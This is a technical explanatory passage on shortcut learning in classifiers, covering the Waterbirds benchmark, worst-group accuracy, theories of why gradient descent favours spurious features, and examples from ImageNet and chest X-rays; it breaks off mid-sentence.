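# Shortcut learning and how model selection for accuracy affects it

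## What a shortcut is, and how a model is trained and chosen

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine learning model gets the right answers by using a rule its makers didn't intend. The rule works on the training data and on test data from the same source, so the usual tests don't detect the problem, but it stops working when the data change. For example, an image classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them will fail to recognise a cow on a beach.

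Training and selection determine which rule a finished model follows. Training fits a model to examples. Selection then picks one model from several candidates, usually by accuracy, the share of held-out examples it classifies correctly. Both steps can favour a rule that relies on the grass in an image over one that relies on the cow.

### The Waterbirds dataset

Much of the research on shortcuts uses Waterbirds, a small, artificial collection of pictures. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* to study what a classifier does when an object and its background usually go together. They started from an existing set of bird photographs and sorted the species into two classes. Seabirds (such as gulls and puffins) and waterfowl (such as mallards and grebes) count as waterbirds, and every other species counts as a landbird.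 The photographs came with an exact outline of each bird, so the researchers could cut the birds out and paste them onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) or land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest).

In the training pictures, 95% of the waterbirds are placed on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. The background doesn't affect the right answer, since a gull in a bamboo forest is still a waterbird.

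Bird and background together give four groups, a group being all the examples that share a label and a value of the misleading feature. *ExMap* (2024), a later paper on the same data, lists their sizes:

| Group | Background points to | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | right label | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbirds on water | wrong label | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
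| Waterbirds on land | wrong label | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbirds on water | right label | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |

Examples whose background points to the right label are *aligned*; the others are *conflicting*. A rule that labels a picture "waterbird" whenever the background is water, and "landbird" otherwise, is right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training pictures, or 95%, but wrong on all 240 conflicting ones. Labeling every picture "landbird" would be right 77% of the time.

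Real networks learn something about the birds and rely only partly on the background. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet50, a standard image-recognition network, in the ordinary way. Its accuracy on the test pictures was 97.3% on average but 60.0% in its worst group. More recent results show a similar gap. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) reports 93.6% overall and 74.9% in the worst group for ordinary training, and *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports 91.6% and 70.8%.

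Roder and Schweighofer also trained a network without the 240 conflicting pictures (5% of the training set), so that background predicted the label perfectly. Accuracy fell to 68.4% overall and 33.4% in the worst group.

They also tested general-purpose models without training them on the task. Qwen3-VL-Thinking, a vision-language model from 2025, scored 86.5% overall and 70.6% in its worst group, although they instructed it to ignore the background. CLIP, an older model that matches images to text, scored 60.0% overall and 31.5% in its worst group. Scores as low as CLIP's are weaker evidence of a shortcut, because a model that cannot identify which species are waterbirds would also do badly.

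### Average and worst-group accuracy

Two numbers recur in all of this work. Write Acc(g) for the share of group g that a model classifies correctly, and p(g) for that group's share of all examples. Then, over all groups g:

average accuracy = Σ p(g) · Acc(g)

worst-group accuracy = min Acc(g)

Average accuracy depends mostly on the largest groups. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training pictures, so at those proportions a model that misclassified all of them would lose only 1.2 points of average accuracy, but its worst-group accuracy would be zero.

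Average accuracy can depend heavily on the choice of p(g). In the Waterbirds test set, unlike the training set, each type of bird appears equally often on water and on land. Sagawa and colleagues therefore weight each group by its share of the training pictures when they average. Roder and Schweighofer weight every test picture equally, because in some of their experiments the training and test groups differ. A rule that uses only the background scores 95% with the training weights and 50% with equal weights. The 97.3% and 93.6% above therefore measure slightly different things, but the worst-group figures do not depend on the weights.

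Worst-group accuracy has a price, though. Somebody has to suspect the right shortcut beforehand and label the examples for it.

### Defining a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to more challenging conditions. The *core feature* is the property a model is meant to base its decisions on, here the bird. A *shortcut feature*, or spurious feature, is a property that correlates with the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere, here the background. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the correlation, which is in the data, from the shortcut, which occurs only when a model bases its decisions on that correlation.

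Which feature is core depends on what people want from the model. Steinmann and colleagues note that if the aim were to classify by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird the spurious one. The pictures and labels would be the same in both cases, and a network receives only those, not a definition of a waterbird.

A formal definition comes from Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, a study of models that choose an optimisation algorithm for a given problem. Split the input into a core part c and a shortcut part s, and let y be the label. Their condition amounts to this:

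in training: P(y | c, s) ≠ P(y | c)

in deployment: P(y | c, s) = P(y | c)

A shortcut feature improves prediction of the label during training, even when the core feature is already known, but adds nothing in deployment. For example, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a skin-lesion classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink marks around lesions that doctors had judged cancerous. A doctor may have known things that the photograph does not show, so the ink gave the network information it could not get from the skin. Once the classifier is itself part of making the diagnosis, we should not expect the marks to be there.

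Waterbirds does not fit this definition. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, note that the bird alone determines the label, so the background adds nothing for anyone who has identified the bird, in training or later. The inequality in the definition therefore fails, yet ordinary training still produces networks that depend on the background. Their own, weaker definition requires only that the relation between the shortcut feature and the label change from one data source to another, which covers both the ink and the Waterbirds background. One could also keep the strict definition by letting c stand for whatever the network has extracted about the bird, because the background does help when that information is imperfect.

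The difference matters in practice. With the ink, the most accurate possible predictor on the training distribution has to use the shortcut, so maximizing accuracy there conflicts with the intended behaviour. With Waterbirds, a network can score perfectly using the bird alone, but the data don't force it to do so.

Researchers have not settled on one definition of a shortcut. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) identifies three in use: a feature that gives high accuracy until the data distribution shifts, a feature whose correlation with the label is not causal, and a feature that small adversarial changes to the input can disrupt. The first is the easiest to use when comparing models, because it requires a second dataset but no causal theory.

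### How a shortcut differs from overfitting

A model overfits when it learns peculiarities of its training examples that do not recur in fresh examples from the same source. The standard safeguard is to test the model on data held back at random. This test is *in-distribution*, meaning that the training and test examples come from the same source. A model that relies on a shortcut passes it, because the held-out pictures have the same kinds of lakes and forests behind the same kinds of birds. Exposing the shortcut requires an *out-of-distribution* test, which uses data from a source where the relation between features and labels may differ.

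Geirhos and colleagues illustrate shortcuts with a toy task, distinguishing stars from moons. In their training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve the task: go by shape, go by location, or count white pixels, since the moons are smaller. No in-distribution test can distinguish these rules. A simple network trained on the images scored very well on new ones of the same kind, but dropped to random guessing when location no longer matched the category, because it had learned to go by location.

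Overfitting and shortcuts can also occur in the same network. The Waterbirds network of Sagawa and colleagues classified every training picture correctly, including the conflicting ones, but classified only 60.0% correctly in its worst test group. It had fitted the rare conflicting pictures without learning a rule that worked on new ones like them. This had little effect on its average accuracy because the groups of conflicting pictures are so small.

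### Where the idea comes from

In the early 1900s a German horse called Clever Hans appeared to read, count and do sums, tapping out the answers with a hoof. A commission found no trickery in 1904. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions one at a time, as he describes in *Clever Hans* (1907). When people showed Hans cards with numbers on them, he got 98% of 42 answers right if the questioner knew the number, but only 8% of 49 if nobody present knew it. In tests with large blinders, he got 89% of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner and 6% of 35 when he could not. His cue was a slight upward jerk of the head, which questioners made involuntarily as the taps reached the right number.

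More of the usual performances would never have exposed this, because the questioner always knew the answer. Changing the questioner didn't expose it either, since Hans spelled out three words for Pfungst without an error, as long as Pfungst knew where the letters were on the board. A shortcut keeps working under new conditions if its cue still indicates the correct answer.

Machine learning researchers have described the same pattern under different names, including dataset bias, covariate shift and the Clever Hans effect. Geirhos and colleagues argued in 2020 that these failures were symptoms of one problem, which they called shortcut learning. Their examples included an image classifier that relied on grass to recognise cows, a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise hospitals, and a language model whose accuracy fell to chance when superficial word patterns were removed from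 its test. The new name caught on, but the older ones remained in use, and Steinmann and colleagues complained in 2024 that researchers were still working on the same problem separately under different terms.

### How a model is trained and chosen

A neural network is a formula with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights. Ordinary training, or *empirical risk minimisation*, looks for the weights θ that make the average loss over the n training examples as small as possible:

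θ̂ = argmin over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an example, yᵢ is its label, and the loss ℓ measures how far the network's output is from the label. The formula weights every example equally and does not distinguish birds from backgrounds. Any weights that reduce the loss are acceptable, and features that are easy to learn tend to reduce it early in training.

The formula does not specify the *hyperparameters*, which are settings that training does not learn, such as the learning rate (how far the weights move at each step). It also does not specify when to stop training. Training passes over the data many times, and each saved state of the weights, called a checkpoint, is a usable model. The usual procedure, called *model selection*, is to try several settings, score all the resulting models on a *validation set* of held-out examples, and keep the best. Its most common form within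 a single training run is *early stopping*, which keeps the checkpoint with the best validation score instead of the last one.

In one comparison, Sagawa and colleagues tried three strengths of a penalty on large weights and, for each, kept the checkpoint with the best worst-group validation accuracy. Roder and Schweighofer stopped training early based on plain validation accuracy, to avoid using any information about the backgrounds. Outside research datasets, plain accuracy is often the only option because nobody has labelled the shortcut feature or knows what it is.

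Plain validation accuracy does little to filter out models that rely on shortcuts. D'Amour and colleagues describe the standard procedure as training a model and then checking it on held-out data from the same source. Many models can pass that check equally well but behave very differently in use, even when they differ only in the random numbers that started their training. Choosing among them by accuracy is therefore arbitrary. When candidates' scores do differ, the model that relies more on the shortcut may score higher.

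Waterbirds is a lenient setting for studying this because the backgrounds in its validation set are balanced. Sagawa and colleagues did this on purpose, to get steady estimates for the rare groups, and they stress that a typical project would split off part of its training data at random. A random split of the same size, 1,199 pictures, would contain about 14 waterbirds on land, so one picture would change that group's accuracy by seven points. The background-only rule would score about 95% on such a split but scores 50% on the balanced validation set, so even plain accuracy penalises the shortcut heavily there.

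## Why training learns the shortcut

Networks can fit the Waterbirds data without relying on the background, so how training reaches a low loss explains much of why they rely on it. Gradient descent, the usual method, starts from small random weights and repeatedly moves them in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. A feature that reduces the loss quickly therefore gains large weights early, whether or not it belongs to the task. Further training sometimes, but not always, removes those weights.

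### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two properties of a feature. Its *predictivity* is how often it gives the right label, and its *availability* is how easily a network can extract it from the input. In the Waterbirds training set, the bird has a predictivity of 100% and the background 95%. But the background is more available, because it covers a large area and because telling a lake from a forest is easier than telling a gull from a crow.

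To vary the two properties separately, they built artificial datasets. Each example starts from two numbers, z_c for the core feature and z_s for the shortcut, and the sign of each number indicates the label with a chosen reliability. They fixed this reliability at 90% for the core feature and set it at 90% or lower for the shortcut. The input x is then a list of 100 numbers:

x = α_s · z_s · w_s + α_c · z_c · w_c

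Here w_s and w_c are fixed random directions, and α_s and α_c are amplification factors. Raising α_s makes the shortcut take up more of the input without making it more informative, much as enlarging an object in a photograph would.

Neither feature is always right, so even the best possible classifier relies partly on the shortcut. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each network with that optimal classifier. They ran the two classifiers on a grid of 900 combinations of z_s and z_c and scored how much more closely each one's decisions followed z_s than z_c. A network's *shortcut bias* is its score minus the optimal classifier's score, and it can range from −1 to 1.

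When both features had 90% predictivity, the networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied on the shortcut even when it was less predictive than the core feature, and one such network had a bias of 0.53. Linear models were relatively unbiased, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce a bias. The bias also grew as the researchers added layers, in a test where the shortcut had 85% predictivity and was amplified 64 times as much as the core feature.

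They found the same pattern in images of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label. ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet50, relied on the larger shape even when the smaller one predicted the label better.

On Waterbirds, they fixed the bird's predictivity at 99% and varied the background's. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on conflicting pictures fell much further than an optimal classifier's would have. This alone is weak evidence for availability, because it only shows that predictivity doesn't explain the result. Stronger evidence is that accuracy on conflicting pictures rose when they enlarged the bird, cut patches out of the background or removed the background's colour, none of which affects how often the background matches the label.

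### A worked example

A model with two weights shows how availability can outweigh predictivity. The label y is either +1 or −1. The core feature equals y on every example. The shortcut feature equals 3y on 95% of examples and −3y on the other 5%. The model multiplies the core feature by a weight a and the shortcut by a weight b, adds the results, and predicts the sign of the sum.

Multiplying that sum by y gives the *margin* m, which is positive when the prediction is right:

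aligned examples: m = a + 3b

conflicting examples: m = a − 3b

The logistic loss, a standard choice for classification, is ln(1 + e^(−m)). Under this loss each example pushes the weights in the direction that raises its own margin, with a force of 1/(1 + e^m). At zero weights every margin is zero and every force is 0.5. With a learning rate of 1, the first step is therefore:

a = 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

b = 0.5 × (0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 3) = 1.35

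The margin is now 4.55 on aligned examples and −3.55 on conflicting ones. The model has an accuracy of 95%, but it gets every conflicting example wrong even though one of its two inputs is the right answer.

The scale of the shortcut causes this. If B is that scale and ε is the share of conflicting examples, the margin on conflicting examples after the first step is ½ · (1 − B²(1 − 2ε)). If B were 1 instead of 3, the margin would be 0.05 and the model would already classify everything correctly. After the first step with B at 3, a shortcut that is right only 56% of the time is enough to override a feature that is always right.

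Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, proved a similar condition for very wide networks. The network learns the shortcut first if the shortcut's strength, multiplied by (1 − 2ε), exceeds the core feature's strength. If the strengths here are 3 and 1, the condition holds, since 3 × 0.9 = 2.7, which is greater than 1. They also trained a ResNet50 on Waterbirds and, during training, recorded its output for the whole picture of a landbird on land, for the bird alone and for the background alone. The output for the background settled much sooner than the output for the bird.

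In the two-weight model, the next steps begin to undo the damage. The aligned examples now have large margins, so each exerts a force of only about 0.01, against 0.97 for each conflicting example. Although conflicting examples are rare, their combined push is about five times as strong, and the shortcut's weight starts to fall:

| Steps | Core weight a | Shortcut weight b | Margin, aligned | Margin, conflicting | Accuracy |
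|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.35 | 4.55 | −3.55 | 95% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.23 | 4.26 | −3.14 | 95% |
| 10 | 1.10 | 0.76 | 3.38 | −1.17 | 95% |
| 22 | 1.82 | 0.62 | 3.68 | −0.03 | 95% |
| 23 | 1.87 | 0.61 | 3.71 | 0.03 | 100% |

When a linear model can separate the classes perfectly, gradient descent on the logistic loss gradually turns the weights towards the *maximum-margin solution*, the shortest weight vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1. Here that vector must satisfy a + 3b ≥ 1 and a − 3b ≥ 1. Adding the two conditions gives a ≥ 1, so the shortest solution is a = 1 and b = 0, which puts no weight on the shortcut.

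### Statistical skew: unlearning is slow

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied this same task in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*. They found it puzzling that the task's maximum-margin solution ignores the shortcut while real networks use it, even though the task has the same four groups as a dataset like Waterbirds.

One part of their answer is that training takes a very long time to reach that solution. In the worked example, the shortcut's weight stops falling when the pushes from aligned and conflicting examples cancel. For large margins, that happens when

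0.95 · e^(−(a + 3b)) = 0.05 · e^(−(a − 3b))

which gives 3b = ½ · ln 19, or about 1.47. The shortcut's contribution to the output stays near that value and never disappears. It only becomes relatively unimportant as the core weight grows, and the core weight grows roughly like the logarithm of the number of steps. Multiplying the training time by ten adds only about 2.3 to it.

Nagarajan and colleagues proved that the ratio of the two contributions shrinks at this logarithmic rate in a broader class of linear tasks, and more slowly when the shortcut is more strongly correlated with the label. They call this cause of failure *statistical skew*. The model learns the correlation in the first steps of training because every example then has equal influence on the weights. By the time the conflicting examples have the most influence, every example's influence is small.

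The leftover weight does no harm while the shortcut keeps its usual size. If the shortcut were much larger when the model is used, say 30 instead of 3, it could outweigh the core feature again.

One test for statistical skew in real networks used two copies of a set of images, with an added shortcut that agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed in the other. Repeating the agreeing copy until it was ten times as large added no new points, so it left the maximum-margin solution unchanged. Even so, networks trained on the repeated data relied more on the shortcut than networks trained on the balanced data. This held for a simple network on handwritten digits and for a ResNet on small photographs.

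### The maximum margin can itself favour the shortcut

The worked example also leaves out the unique details that every photograph has. Puli and colleagues represented such details with 298 random numbers per example. Their core feature was again always right. The shortcut had a scale of 10 and was right on 90% of the 1,000 training examples but only 10% of the test examples.

After 50,000 passes over the data, the linear model classified every training example correctly, with a loss of around one billionth. It still did worse than chance on the test data, classifying about 90% of new aligned examples correctly but only about 30% of new conflicting ones. More training could not have helped much, because the maximum-margin solution for these data relies on the shortcut.

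Training learns the shortcut because the maximum-margin solution keeps the weights small, and the shortcut needs a smaller weight than the core feature to produce the same margin. A weight of 1 on the core feature gives every example a margin of 1. A weight of only 0.1 on the shortcut gives all aligned examples that same margin, but it lowers the margin of each conflicting example by 1.

The model can make up the difference by memorising the conflicting examples. The random numbers of one example form a vector about 17 units long, so adding a weight vector of length about 0.06 along it raises that example's margin by 1. This hardly affects other examples, because random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. If there are few enough conflicting examples, using the shortcut and memorising them requires a shorter weight vector than relying mainly on the core feature.

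Puli and colleagues proved that this happens with high probability if fewer than a tenth of the examples conflict with the shortcut, the random details have enough dimensions relative to the number of conflicting examples, and the shortcut's scale is large enough. The resulting model is right on at most half of new conflicting examples, because the details it memorised do not recur in them.

The proof shows that shortcut learning does not require a network to have more weights than training examples, though a common explanation is that the extra weights give it room to memorise. In the experiment, the model had 300 weights and 1,000 examples.

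The result fits the Waterbirds network of Sagawa and colleagues, which classified all its conflicting training pictures correctly but did badly on new ones. However, the theorem covers only linear models, with a shortcut much larger in scale than the core feature.

### Geometric skew

Nagarajan and colleagues had earlier made a related argument without adding random details. They transformed images of handwritten digits so that a linear model could separate the classes, then measured the length of the maximum-margin weights. The length grew with the number of images, so fitting only the few images that conflict with the shortcut takes much shorter weights than fitting all of them. A model can therefore keep its weights shorter by using the shortcut for the majority of images, which agree with it, and the digits themselves mainly for the rest.

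They call the gap between the two lengths *geometric skew*. Let r be the length needed for the conflicting examples alone, divided by the length needed for all examples, both using only the core features. For a shortcut that takes the values +1 and −1, its weight in the maximum-margin solution satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ shortcut weight ≤ 1/r − 1

If r is 0.04, the weight is at least 0.6. Flipping the shortcut on a typical example then lowers its margin by at least 1.2, which is enough to turn a margin of 1 into a wrong answer. If r is 1, the upper bound on the weight is zero, so the model ignores the shortcut.

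This argument applies to more natural data than the random-number model, but it relies on the observed growth in length without explaining it. Puli and colleagues also object that a nonzero shortcut weight need not cause errors, and give an example of a model that has one and still scores 100% on the test data. Their theorem gives conditions under which accuracy on new conflicting examples does fall to chance or below.

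Nagarajan and colleagues showed that, on the linear tasks they considered, a model trained without either skew does not rely on the shortcut. Those tasks are deliberately easy. The core features fully determine the label, the shortcut has only two values, and within each class it is independent of the core features. Nagarajan and colleagues expect other causes of failure in deep networks and harder tasks.

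### Training for equal margins

A different loss might help if large margins on aligned examples are part of the problem. Puli and colleagues observe that a model using only the core feature in their task gives every example the same margin, while using the shortcut raises some margins and lowers others. They prove that when there are more training examples than input features, any linear model with equal margins on all the examples must ignore both the shortcut and the random details.

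They therefore proposed losses that stop rewarding a margin once it is large enough. The simplest adds a penalty on the square of the model's output f, with λ setting its strength:

loss = ln(1 + e^(−m)) + λ · f²

Other researchers had introduced this penalty earlier, for different theoretical reasons, and called it *spectral decoupling*. Puli and colleagues tested it on Waterbirds and two other common datasets, CelebA and CivilComments. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and the shortcut is gender. In CivilComments, the task is to recognise toxic online comments, and the shortcut is mentions of demographic groups.

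Neither training nor the choice of settings used information about the shortcuts. The penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 69.1% to 78.7% on Waterbirds, from 57.5% to 70.3% on CelebA and from 60.7% to 67.8% on CivilComments. These are averages over only two runs, but three other losses built on the same idea also beat ordinary training on all three datasets. The remaining errors suggest that large margins are only part of the problem, and some groups may also be harder to classify for other reasons.

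### When the core feature is harder to compute

In the linear examples, the model can read the core feature directly from the input. Recognising a bird takes a more complicated calculation. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies one of the simplest tasks that require such a calculation.

Each input consists of d numbers, each either +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). Neither number alone helps predict the label, so the network has to combine them. The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label on all but a fraction ε of examples. The other numbers are random.

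The network has two layers, with hidden units called ReLUs that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Training uses stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from a batch of examples instead of the whole dataset. Every batch here is new, so memorising individual examples cannot help.

At first, the weights for the shortcut and for the XOR signal both tend to grow by a constant factor per step. The shortcut also gets an initial push roughly √d times larger, where d is the input dimension (about 100 times for d = 10,000), because it correlates directly with the label, so the network soon predicts from the shortcut alone.

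After that, the shortcut keeps the network from learning the signal. Aligned examples make up nearly all the data, and the shortcut now gives them such large margins that they barely change the weights. Without the shortcut, those examples would have taught the network XOR. Earlier work had established roughly how many examples such a network needs to learn XOR when there is no shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that, with the shortcut present, a network trained on that many examples approaches 100% accuracy on aligned examples and 0% on conflicting ones as d grows.

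The proof assumes an extreme correlation, in which the share of conflicting examples, ε, shrinks towards zero as the inputs get longer. The outcome can differ if ε stays fixed. In simulations with enough conflicting examples, the shortcut's weights first grew and then shrank, and some hidden units learned the XOR signal. The network developed separate groups of units for the signal and the shortcut, and never completely lost the shortcut.

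A simplified calculation for a single unit suggests how long this takes. Once the shortcut has reached its equilibrium, the XOR signal grows at the rate

R = 2ε(1 − ε) · ln((1 − ε)/ε)

This comes to 0.28 when 5% of examples conflict, 0.09 at 1% and 0.014 at 0.1%. The signal therefore takes at least twenty times as long to overtake the shortcut at 0.1% as at 5%. The formula ignores interactions between units, and LaBonte and Muthukumar leave the full analysis open.

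Li and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion using a model from evolutionary game theory, in which training examples are players and the features they reinforce are strategies. In their model, computing each step from the whole dataset favours the shortcut, while small batches favour the core feature. However, they assume the network already contains separate parts for the two features. In the XOR simulations, such parts appeared only when conflicting examples were common enough. The XOR proof also requires very large batches, which remove most of the randomness that helps the core feature in the game-theoretic model.

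*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as compression instead of following the training steps. The best rule minimises the combined length of its own description and the extra information needed to recover the labels from it. A complicated rule is therefore best only if there are enough examples to make up for its longer description.

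In Waterbirds, predicting from the background is wrong on 5% of training pictures. Recording which ones takes about 0.29 bits per picture, or about 1,370 bits for all 4,795. A rule that recognises the birds is therefore better only if its description is less than about 1,370 bits longer than that of the background rule. Ten times as many pictures, with the same share of conflicting ones, would raise this limit to about 13,700 bits. On a partly synthetic benchmark, Marty and colleagues found that networks switched features in the same order as the best compressors. The theory does not explain how gradient descent finds the rule that a good compressor would choose.

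### Shortcuts and the neural tangent kernel

When training adjusts a network to give a higher output on one picture, its output on other pictures changes too. The *neural tangent kernel* measures this effect. For two inputs x and x′, it is

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

where ∇f(x) lists how much the output on x changes with each weight. If K is large, learning about one picture strongly affects the prediction for the other. During training, K usually changes, but in the theoretical limit of an infinitely wide network it stays fixed, which makes the mathematics manageable.

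The kernel has *eigenfunctions*, which are patterns of outputs across the inputs, each of which training fits independently. One pattern might be roughly "positive on water, negative on land". Each pattern has an eigenvalue κ. With a squared-error loss and learning rate η, the error along that pattern after time t is proportional to e^(−ηκt). If one pattern's eigenvalue is ten times another's, its error falls by a factor of about 1,000 in the time the other's error takes to halve.

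Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) argue in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* that shortcuts are the patterns with the largest eigenvalues. They analysed linear networks on data that form clusters, as the Waterbirds pictures do by background. A cluster with a larger share of the data produces a larger eigenvalue, so the network learns the features of the aligned majority first.

They also calculated how much weight each cluster's direction has when training is complete. If the clusters lie in perpendicular directions, the size of this weight is

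weight = πM / (S + πM²)

Here π is the cluster's share of the data, M is the distance of its centre from the origin, and S is the average variance within clusters. For example, a dataset might have two large clusters with 47.5% of the data each and two small ones with 2.5% each, with M = 1. If S is 1, a large cluster gets a weight of 0.32 and a small one 0.02. If S is 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.71. The large clusters therefore dominate the trained model more when examples vary more within their clusters.

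This reason for shortcut reliance does not depend on maximising margins, because the formula applies to the squared-error loss, which penalises margins that are too large as well as too small. Lim and colleagues showed that a very strong output penalty of the kind Puli and colleagues recommend leads to the same decision boundary as squared error, so the majority's features can still dominate.

The two results are compatible because they assume different data. In Puli and colleagues' task, the core feature is exactly +1 or −1, so equal margins are possible and squared error would also find the core feature. When the data form scattered clusters, no linear model can give every example the same margin. Real images are probably closer to the scattered case, at least for a linear model. This may be part of why the penalty helped on Waterbirds without closing the gap.

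Using the tangent kernel of two-layer networks, Hermann and colleagues derived that availability does not affect which features linear networks favour, while ReLU networks always favour the more available of two equally predictive features. They assumed very tight clusters and replaced the exact ReLU kernel with a simpler approximation. Lim and colleagues consider the assumption of tight clusters risky for real data. In their own analysis, even a linear network favours the majority's features once the clusters have some spread.

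Lim and colleagues tested their account on a ResNet-18 by measuring how closely different labellings of the pictures matched the network's leading eigenfunctions. On both Waterbirds and CelebA, the shortcut labels matched these eigenfunctions better than the true labels. But the researchers had found the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's own predictions, so the test partly confirms that networks predict what their kernels make easy to learn. A more independent test used handwritten digits with a small patch in the corner as the shortcut. Enlarging the patch from 1×1 to 7×7 pixels made the shortcut match the leading eigenfunctions of a simple ReLU network more closely.

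The result about learning speed requires an infinitely wide network, but the formula for the finished weights does not. A cluster whose centre is far from the origin has a larger eigenvalue, but its direction can end up with a smaller final weight, so the order in which a network learns features does not always predict how much it finally uses them.

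## Shortcuts found in image, medical and text classifiers

Researchers built Waterbirds to contain a shortcut, so results on it don't show how common shortcuts are in ordinary data. Studies of other photographs, chest X-rays, text and tables of numbers provide some evidence of that. In some of these studies the researchers planted the shortcut, and in others they found one already in the data.

### Images

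ImageNet is a collection of over a million web photographs in 1,000 classes, and for years it was the standard test for image classifiers. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found a shortcut in ImageNet's "carton" class. Many of the training pictures in this class carry a Chinese-character watermark naming a carton factory or a contact person there. None of the carton pictures in the validation set has one, and a ResNet-50 recognised only 48% of them, compared with 76% of all validation pictures.

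Researchers tested whether networks use the watermark by overlaying a similar one on every validation picture. The ResNet-50's accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points, while its accuracy over all classes fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. The rise is better evidence of a shortcut than the fall, because the watermark probably also lowers accuracy by covering part of the object. The average probability that the network gave to "carton" rose by only 7.6 points, which is too little to explain the whole fall.

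Larger models lost less accuracy overall, but every model tested did better on cartons with the watermark. CLIP gained 12 to 16 points on these cartons, even though it wasn't trained on ImageNet's labels. One likely reason is that LAION, a huge web collection used to train some versions of CLIP, also contains watermarked cartons.

Other shortcuts are hard to spot by looking at the pictures. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, called *frequencies*, with different widths and directions. A texture such as fine stripes depends on only a few of them. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, searched for small sets of frequencies from which a network can recognise a class. Their method deletes all but a random subset of frequencies from the pictures, measures the network's loss on each class, keeps the subsets with the lowest loss and repeats this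 with finer pieces. It ends with about 5% of the frequencies for each ImageNet class. If the network still recognises a large enough share of the class's images from those alone, they count the class as having a frequency shortcut.

The strongest case was "window screen", where a ResNet18 recognised 66% of the full pictures and 94% of the filtered ones, so the content that the filter removed had apparently interfered with recognition. These percentages cover only pictures of window screens, so they would not show whether the filter also makes many other things look like window screens.

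The effect of these shortcuts depended on how the images changed. The networks did better on the shortcut classes than on the others when pictures were altered with noise, blur or simulated weather, which leave most textures in place. They did worse on the shortcut classes when tested on cartoons, paintings and toys, whose textures differ from those of photographs. CCT, a small transformer, had the most frequency shortcuts of the four networks tested, yet it matched a ResNet50 on ImageNet and beat it on the altered pictures, 57.7% to 48.9%. A test set that preserves textures can therefore make a network look robust when it would fail on drawings.

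Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts*, varied the strength of a shortcut. Trucks in driving datasets are often white. The researchers cropped pictures of trucks and buses and built four datasets in which the probability that a truck was white ranged from 0.75 to 0.9. From the lowest probability to the highest, accuracy for trucks rose by 4.2% on equally biased test data, but average precision for trucks (a score that penalises both missed objects and false detections) fell by 21% on the original test data, which did not have the added bias.

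Part of the rise occurred because the biased test data changed along with the training data. A rule that labels every white vehicle a truck would find 75% of the trucks in the first test set and 90% in the last. The fall is more informative because the original test data stayed the same. Li, Xu and colleagues offer the experiment as an illustration and concede that fully measuring the effect would be difficult.

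### Chest X-rays

Medical studies usually report the *AUROC* (or AUC), the probability that a model gives a random patient with the disease a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. Of the Mount Sinai X-rays, 34.2% were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with only 1.2% of the NIH ones. A network trained to identify the hospital from the image was right more than 99.9% of the time for both hospitals.

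Knowing the hospital is enough for a good score on the combined data. Suppose a model gives every Mount Sinai X-ray the same high score and every NIH X-ray the same low one. Then

AUROC = ½ · (1 + a − b)

where a is the share of pneumonia X-rays that come from Mount Sinai and b is the share of the other X-rays that do. Here a is 0.915 and b is 0.201, which gives 0.857. On their test set, Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule, which ignores the lungs entirely.

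Their network scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on X-rays from a third source, Indiana University's patient network. It would be wrong to conclude that the network had become worse at recognising pneumonia:

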